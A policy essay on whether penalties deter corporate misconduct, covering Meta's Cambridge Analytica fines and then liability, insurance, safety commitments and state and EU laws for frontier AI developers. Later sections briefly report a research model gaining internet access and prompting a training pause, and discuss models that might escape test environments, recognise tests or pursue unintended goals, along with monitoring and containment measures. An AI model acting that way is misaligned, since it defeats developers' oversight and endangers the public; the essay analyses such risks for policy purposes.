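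MediaPost's *New Mexico Wants Meta Fined At Least $35 Billion* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers had urged Judge Mathew to "speak to Meta in the only language it understands". Even a penalty of $40 billion would have been about 2.2 per cent of Meta's market value, and the shares of large technology companies often move that much in a day for no particular reason. This suggests that shareholders are unlikely to press Meta to change because of a penalty. Managers may care about a legal bill that investors ignore, however, so the share price cannot show whether a penalty works.

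### What other companies did

A penalty can also deter other companies. Two episodes from 2018 and 2019 suggest that the Facebook case did so to some extent, with both good and bad results.

Twitter, like Facebook, had asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts and then used the numbers for advertising. The FTC announced charges against Facebook over this practice in July 2019. Twitter stopped it that September and disclosed it in October. Twitter called the use accidental and did not mention Facebook, so only the timing suggests a link, but two months is about how long a company would need to check its own systems after reading about a competitor's settlement. Twitter still paid the FTC $150 million over the practice in 2022.

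In March 2018, the month of the Cambridge Analytica stories, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that gave apps access to private profile details of users' friends. It fixed the flaw but did not tell users. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2018 that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and comparisons with Facebook. The flaw exposed up to 500,000 accounts, and as many as 438 apps could have used it. Google said it had found no evidence of misuse.

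The prospect of punishment therefore seems to have encouraged one company to look for a problem and Google to hide one. Becker's model allows for both responses, and hiding the flaw left Google better off until a newspaper obtained the memo.

### What research has found about fines

Researchers have seldom tested whether a privacy fine changes what companies do with data. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review of studies of Europe's data protection regulation, found that fines were the topic researchers had studied most. But the studies of fines it describes compare the amounts in different countries, which ranged from €90 to €50 million, or use machine learning to predict them. Studies like these explain regulators' behaviour but provide little evidence about how companies respond.

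*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) tried to measure how one prominent French fine affected web use. The fine's timing matches the €50 million fine that France imposed on Google in January 2019. The study followed 1,104 websites registered outside the EU for 83 weeks, up to December 2019. For each site, it compared use by people inside the EU with use by people outside it, so that anything affecting the whole site would cancel out, and looked for a change after the fine.

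Use by French visitors did not change more than use elsewhere in the EU, as it should have if the fine had mattered mainly in France, and the estimate was similar with France left out. The fine may have made enforcement more credible across Europe, but the change could also be the continuation of a trend that began with the regulation itself. The study measured visits to websites rather than how those websites handled data, and it covered only one event, so it offers little evidence either way on whether fines change companies' conduct.

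Laws that punish companies through publicity have been studied more. Every American state requires a company to tell people when a breach may have exposed their data, and the main threat to the company is the loss of customers' trust. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws far from settled. Economists who compared states before and after they adopted such laws found no fall in the number or size of breaches, possibly because few people notice the letters companies send. The publicity about Facebook in 2018 was far greater, so its 14 per cent loss of market value does not contradict this finding.

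Stronger evidence comes from pollution control. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill, and warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

Those mills had to measure their discharges into rivers and report them regularly to the authorities, so they knew a violation would probably be discovered. Facebook kept poor records of what developers had taken, and its assessor relied on management's own description of the company's controls. The mills' fines were also tiny compared with Facebook's. If the comparison holds, regulators would gain more from finding violations early and often than from imposing a larger fine at the end.

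The FTC's privacy orders come closest to this kind of regular supervision, but their record is poor. Google, Facebook and Twitter accepted orders in 2011 or 2012, and all three later paid penalties for breaking them. They are not a fair sample, because the FTC can fine only companies already under an order and watches those companies more closely. No one knows how the three would have behaved without an order. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018) cited the failure of Facebook's assessments as evidence that its 2012 order was inadequate. Facebook's 2020 order has stricter terms.

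*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) distinguishes companies that break the law knowingly, which need a credible threat, from those that break it through ignorance, which may respond better to guidance. It notes that a fine of €1 million is no threat to a company with billions in profit. Judge Mathew's findings put Facebook in the first group. If those findings survive the appeal, more guidance would have done little to change its behaviour.

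### Why the sums differ so much

The app collected data the same way in every country, but for each person whose data it may have reached, Facebook paid about 65 cents in Britain, about $100 in Australia and nothing in Canada. If New Mexico's judgment stands, Meta will owe about $71,000 for each of the 350,000 residents the attorney general believes the leak affected, though that judgment also covers hate speech and other subjects.

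Legal limits explain the low sums in Britain and Canada, where the regulators found much the same faults as the FTC did.

The FTC could fine Facebook because the company was already under an FTC order, but it could not fine Cambridge Analytica, which had lied to the survey-takers more directly but was under no earlier order. If Facebook had refused to settle in 2011 and the FTC had dropped the case, the agency would have had little power in 2019 to obtain a civil penalty for the same conduct.

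The method of counting violations matters most when a law sets a maximum penalty per violation. The FTC counted page views and New Mexico's jury multiplied statements by people, so each reached a total maximum far above any sum a court would impose. The law professors Reuters interviewed saw the counting as the weak point of New Mexico's award (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). Peter Ormerod of Villanova University called the counting of people who may never have seen a statement the "most vulnerable" part of the judgment. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to counting the same person many times, asking, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?"

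Meta has more to gain from Goldman's objection than from the other. New Mexico had 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020 out of 2.1 million residents. If the courts counted only users, the number of violations would fall by about a third, and the maximum penalty would still be about $146 billion. If they also counted each user only once, as Goldman's question implies, the maximum would fall to $7 billion. At the rate of about $570 per violation that the judge's total implies, the penalty would then be only $0.8 billion.

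The amounts differ so much between states because some were readier to go to trial. Colorado's share of the August settlement is about $1.90 per resident, while New Mexico's judgment is about $11,900 per resident. Even the lowest penalty Meta proposed after losing to New Mexico, $345 million, was three-quarters of what it had agreed to pay 46 states and two territories combined.

The average share in that settlement was $9.6 million. A state with a 3 per cent chance of winning as much as Meta's lowest proposal would, on average, have won slightly more at trial, before legal costs and delay. The states could not have known this in August, because no jury had yet heard the case, and the District of Columbia's experience gave them reason to be cautious. They also wanted the child-safety terms, which include an option for young users to see a feed that no algorithm has personalised (Smalley,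 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Now that one state has won, the next group of states to pursue a company over deception will probably ask for more.

### Punishment and compensation

How much a payment deters a company depends on the amount, whoever receives it, so Meta's $725 million payment to users should deter it as much as a fine of that size would, while also compensating them. But only about $570 million of the $6.3 billion, or 9 per cent, was left for people whose data Facebook had exposed. Almost all of that came from the users' class action, and the rest came from Australia. Users will not receive any of New Mexico's award either.

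The Delaware settlement did not compensate the users or visibly deter the directors, who were covered by insurance. The FTC's penalty did not compensate anyone either, and the best argument for it is deterrence, for which there is little evidence.

Meta's choices in court may be the best guide to which penalties it most wants to avoid. It agreed to the FTC's $5 billion penalty 16 months after the scandal broke. But since May 2023 it has fought an FTC proposal that includes no fine but would stop it making money from minors' data and could delay its new products. TikTok offered $100 million to escape an order with about three years left to run. Both companies have treated fines as a cost they can plan for, and restrictions on their business as worth years of litigation or a large payment to avoid.

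## Would later penalties deter risky frontier AI deployment?

Meta has paid every penalty so far and carried on. A frontier AI developer might find that harder, because an AI accident could do far more damage than a data leak. But the damage could also be permanent and come years before any court rules.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, set out when a society should rely on liability and when it should set rules in advance. Shavell named four considerations: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, can pay, and expect their victims to sue. It is also fairly cheap, because courts get involved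 only after something goes wrong. Shavell thought governments already roughly followed this logic, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious health and environmental hazards directly.

| Consideration | Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | Facebook, though it kept poor records | The developers, though they are often unsure themselves |
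| Ability to pay | Facebook could pay easily, Cambridge Analytica not at all | The richest could pay tens of billions of dollars, but nobody could pay for the worst cases |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High until a whistleblower spoke to journalists | Low for visible accidents, high when a user does the harm |
| Cost of running the system | More than eight years of litigation in several countries | Litigation would be just as slow, but officials would have only a few companies to supervise |

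The strongest argument for AI liability is that developers know more than officials, since a developer has its own test results and incident logs and officials see only what it gives them. But developers don't understand their models as well as a chemical company understands its plant. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined a large amount of Anthropic's private data in autumn 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed.

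### Harm larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a company behaves when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. In his model the company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm L. Society does best when the company minimises

x + p(x) × L

But a company with assets of y can lose no more than y. Unless it is especially averse to risk, it will minimise x + p(x) × y instead.

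Suppose an AI developer has $130 billion, and one of its models has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance and prevent $5 billion of expected damage, so the developer ought to buy it. But the developer can't pay more than the $130 billion it has, so the precaution would cut its expected liability by only $650 million, and it will probably go without.

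That is the result under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the negligence rule a company pays only if it was careless, and Shavell showed that this gives a poorer company a stronger incentive to take care. If a court regarded the precaution as proper care, the developer would avoid all liability by buying it, saving $1.3 billion, which is more than the precaution costs. But a court has to know what proper care is, and AI researchers do not agree on how to make a powerful model safe.

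The $130 billion in the example is close to a real figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the registration document that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public, says the company had $131 billion on hand. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used figures from mid-2025 to assess which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could and that many start-ups could not, but was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Little more than a year later, Anthropic had over six times that amount.

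A company's cash also understates what its owners could lose. Investors have valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, and a ruinous judgment would wipe out that value. If the developer in the example had $850 billion at stake, the precaution would save it $4.25 billion, so the developer would buy it under either rule. However, Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

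Insolvency is therefore a smaller obstacle to deterring the richest developers than much of the older writing on AI liability assumed. It still matters for harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war, and liability is useless against a disaster that leaves no working courts. Insolvency also matters for smaller developers, which can reach similar capabilities some months later with far less money.

Shavell suggested other ways to deal with companies that cannot pay. Courts can extend liability to parties that have influence over the company and money of their own, such as a parent company or large investor. The Pennsylvania woman who says ChatGPT injured her has sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have nothing else to lose. A government can also require companies to hold minimum assets, but Shavell warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability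 insurance* (2005) that this may shut out companies that have little money but ought to be allowed to operate.

### Cause, rivals and delay

Whoever sues an AI developer has to connect the harm to the model. This is hard when a user has hurt himself after months of conversation with the model, and harder when a criminal has used it against someone else. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write the malware to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. If the victim finds out, the developer can reply that the attacker would have succeeded with another company's model or without AI.

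Facebook's regulators mostly avoided this problem by punishing poor safeguards and false statements, but private plaintiffs seeking compensation for an AI disaster would still face it.

Competition raises the gain from taking a risk. Suppose releasing a model six months early, without finishing its safety tests, is worth $10 billion to a developer. The developer expects a one in four chance of a penalty five years later and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. By the deterrence condition, the penalty would have to exceed $64 billion to deter the release, about 13 times the FTC's penalty against Facebook. Investors in risky young companies often want returns nearer 40 per cent a year. At that discount rate, the penalty would have to exceed $215 billion.

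Trout thinks this race distorts developers' choices more than their inability to pay does. He doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. The survey is weak evidence, since experts in most fields would say something similar. But Anthropic's filing also supports Trout's argument. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its models could help to build their own successors.

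Supporters of liability can reply that it would slow those rivals too, so nobody would gain by being reckless. That argument works for companies with assets in the same country. Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that liability might do little to deter companies without assets there, although advance rules are also hard to enforce across borders.

Enforcement is also slow compared with AI development. The FTC's settlement came 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, which was fast for these cases. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by August the company was reporting on a more capable model, Mythos 5. At the FTC's pace, a penalty would have arrived two or three such reports too late. A late fine would still serve a purpose because the developer would owe the money, but a court order to change a model that nobody uses any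 more would achieve nothing.

### Charging for the disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the most ambitious case for liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against three scholars who saw liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrived. Weil sees the core problem as developers keeping most of the benefit of a powerful model while outsiders bear most of the risk, and he argues that liability corrects this directly. In his view, it also lets the developer, who knows most about the model, decide how to make it safer, so the government doesn't have to guess the right precaution.

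Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, comparing it in *Your AI Breaks It?* to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people pay for the harm such activities cause, even if they took reasonable care.

Strict liability alone would not cover harms too large for a developer to pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that these make up most of the expected harm, and proposes making developers pay before they occur. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took.

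Suppose a model has a flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs victims $50 million. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would give the developer an expected bill of only $2.5 million. To make the developer also bear the $1 billion in expected harm, a court would have to add $20 billion to the award after the smaller accident.

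That extra award would be 400 times the victims' losses, far above the ratio of ten at which the Supreme Court becomes sceptical. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The proposal might survive if a legislature wrote it into a statute, but jurors would still have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not occur. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the extra award would be $2 billion, and nobody can reliably tell that chance from the one assumed above.

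Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without preventing a catastrophe. A participant in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, who favours the proposal, accepted that liability could give developers strong reasons to get rid of warning signs while leaving the catastrophic risk much as it was. The suggested remedy is to base the extra damages on how much the precautions that would have stopped the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, with no extra award if they would have made no difference to it. This is sensible, but the court would have to make yet another estimate.

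Some near misses also have no victim who could sue. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face had one, but if a model breaks out of its test environment and does no damage, nobody outside the company has lost anything, and the public may not hear about it.

Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, regardless of the size of the award. Zuckerberg's email about privacy settings became public because New Mexico went to trial. Similar evidence about an AI developer's tests could warn other companies and legislators before a worse accident. But it could come too late, or never, as the Delaware settlement showed.

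Even a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, whose writer wants liability at the centre of AI policy, says that liability cannot by itself fund safety research. Developers can use each other's published findings for free, so each has a reason to leave the research to others.

### Can insurers supervise developers?

Compulsory insurance could in theory fix several of these problems at once. The insurer would have money to pay victims, and the developer would pay premiums for its risks every year, even if an accident were far off. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining punitive damages with an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

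In Shavell's 1986 model, a company that must buy full liability cover takes the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, it takes no care, because the insurer pays for all the harm and care doesn't lower the premium. The company would then be more careful without insurance, since its own assets would be at risk.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge AI developers well, given insurers' record with hacking and data breaches. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data. Attackers changed their methods, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers mostly judged customers by a long questionnaire and then set the premium by the company's revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower it. Insurers that wanted to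 look more closely feared losing customers to competitors that did not. Insurers did become good at limiting legal exposure, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep an investigation's findings out of court.

PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness. An outside firm whose customer can go elsewhere tends to ask easy questions.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favorable account of the cyber insurance market, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts may be right, since requiring one well-understood safeguard is much easier than judging a company's whole security. AI has few such well-understood safeguards.

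Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, accepts that an ordinary insurance market would probably do little. Trout proposes one specialised insurer that would cover a handful of developers for catastrophes only, ideally a mutual that they own together. Without competitors, the insurer could demand access from developers. In a mutual, each member would also have a reason to watch the others, because they would all pay for one member's disaster. Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement with an insurer that it owns alone.

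The proposal addresses the worst of the cyber insurers' problems but does less about pricing. METR could not settle what Anthropic's private data meant even after extensive access, and an insurer would have to set a premium using similar evidence. The cover would also stop at around $20 billion, a fraction of the cash Anthropic already has. For the largest developers, almost all the value of such a scheme would come from the inspections.

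Insurers are moving away from covering AI. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing The Information. These exclusions will make some businesses reluctant to use AI, but they hardly affect a developer that can pay its own claims. Insurance also does little unless somebody can sue, because a company that owes its victims nothing has no reason to insure against their claims. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) objected to a suggestion that insurance could make companies bear their own costs without liability.

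Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for companies would make the public pay twice, since many people already have health insurance and would also pay for the companies' insurance through higher prices. This objection is good for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so there is little cover to duplicate.

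### Safety commitments as promises

The Facebook cases suggest a way around the problems of proof and payment. Most of the money came from cases about false statements. Large AI developers now publish policies on how they will test and secure dangerous models. A regulator could treat these policies as promises, compare them with what the company did, and act before any harm occurred. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise disputes the common view that voluntary AI commitments are unenforceable.

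Anthropic has undergone more outside scrutiny than most developers, so its published material offers examples of what could be checked. None of the examples below shows that Anthropic deceived anyone.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then published a second version of its review to account for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report. This process took about three months and did not involve a lawsuit.

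Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, set out its case in numbered claims, including that harmful goals running through a model's behaviour were very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also listed reasons why it could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

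Another question is when Anthropic reached its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. An enforcer who wanted to test them would ask which forecasts Anthropic's managers had seen, and when.

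An AI developer's claim that "the risk is low" is much harder to check against the evidence than Facebook's statements were, because it is a judgement, while whether an app could collect friends' data was a matter of fact. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis, but that an honest opinion is not misleading just because it turns out to be wrong.

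The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's policy on biological weapons. Investors are more likely to care, and the SEC can fine a first offender. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Under the theory the SEC used against Facebook, a company would mislead investors if it said its agents might break into another firm's systems when they already had.

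Outside reviewers can help only as much as companies let them. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Anthropic gave much more access for the November assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers that it had found something it was not allowed to publish, while PwC's reports on Facebook contained no such warning.

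### The incentive to promise less

If regulators punish companies for breaking safety commitments but not for making none, companies can most easily avoid penalties by publishing vaguer commitments. Facebook did something like this when it replaced its control on device makers with one that was easier to meet.

Developers have already made their commitments more conditional. In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down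 alone. OpenAI said in its 2025 policy that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Competition explains these changes better than fear of lawsuits, since almost nobody had tried to enforce such policies when the companies wrote them. But enforcement would encourage the same kind of changes. It would fall hardest on the developers that publish most, and it could lead them to see an embarrassing outside review as a legal risk instead of something that earns them credit. A regulator can reduce these effects by penalizing developers for concealing facts but not for making honest forecasts. Requiring every large developer to publish a policy would be a more complete remedy, because developers could no longer respond by publishing nothing.

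### Three laws that apply beforehand

The European Union, California and New York have all passed advance rules that do this.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | Large developers of the most powerful models |
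| Main duties | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
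| Starts | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California wrote the approach used against Facebook into law with SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can also fine large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the framework or was hurt.

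The fines are tiny, though. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Facebook took in about every nine minutes in 2018. That is not much better than the British cap that limited Facebook's fine to £500,000. California's cap applies to breaches of the law's duties. Schwarcz and Wolff describe it as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, but those figures help to define a catastrophic risk. Victims can still sue for compensation. Oddly, a false safety statement could cost a developer far more under an ordinary consumer protection law like New Mexico's than under a law written for the purpose.

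Schwarcz and Wolff nonetheless think California was wise to choose reporting over liability, because reports would build up the data that cyber insurers never had. Evidence from American paper mills, which had to report their discharges, gives this view some support. Like the mills, a developer that must report incidents is more likely to get caught.

SB 53 lets the developer decide what its framework should say, so a company can comply by making weak commitments and meeting them. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the final version dropped the ban.

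The European law is the strongest of the three. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be more than $6 billion. That is larger than the FTC's penalty in dollars, but only about a third as large as a share of revenue. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which resembles the power over new products that Meta has been trying to deny the FTC since 2023. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the Act, but Meta refused.

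The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect, so nobody can judge from experience whether the penalties are large enough to deter them. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, so Europe is relying mainly on regulation.

The American laws may not last. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the proposed Frontier Act and thinks it would displace so much state law that it might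 be no better than passing nothing. If Congress replaced the state laws with weak federal duties and also blocked state deception claims, neither the state laws nor the claims would deter developers any longer.

Shavell's theory suggests using both regulation and liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares regulation by an agency that knows too little about risk with liability, under which some offenders escape suit and others cannot pay damages. Either could work better than the other, but using both was generally best. For AI, rules could set a minimum standard for every developer, while liability gives developers a reason to address dangers the rules miss.

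### Eleven days in September

No court or regulator has yet stopped a frontier developer from doing something dangerous as quickly as OpenAI stopped itself. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, a New Mexico jury decided that Facebook had lied about matters including its response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal eight years earlier.

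*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes changes OpenAI has made. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models constantly test the barriers around them. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company requires a review based on a written argument that the model is safe before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

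Legal pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some training. In August, two weeks after state attorneys general demanded that it stop the tests behind the Hugging Face hack, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, according to Axios. The FTC's inquiry was also under way by September. Outsiders can't tell how much this pressure mattered compared with the managers' own alarm, so the pause doesn't show that liability is useless. A company that expects to be sued over an accident has a good reason to pause before one happens.

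But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart, and the account of the new safeguards comes from OpenAI itself. Its written commitments are more specific than the remedies Facebook promised in 2018, so it will be easier to check whether OpenAI keeps them.

The new laws would have added little in the time available. California's law covers only certain critical incidents, and this one may not have qualified, since OpenAI reported no injury. Even if it had, the law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident that poses no immediate danger to life. If OpenAI had discovered the problem on the day it stopped work, it could have rebuilt its safeguards and restarted four days before the report was due.
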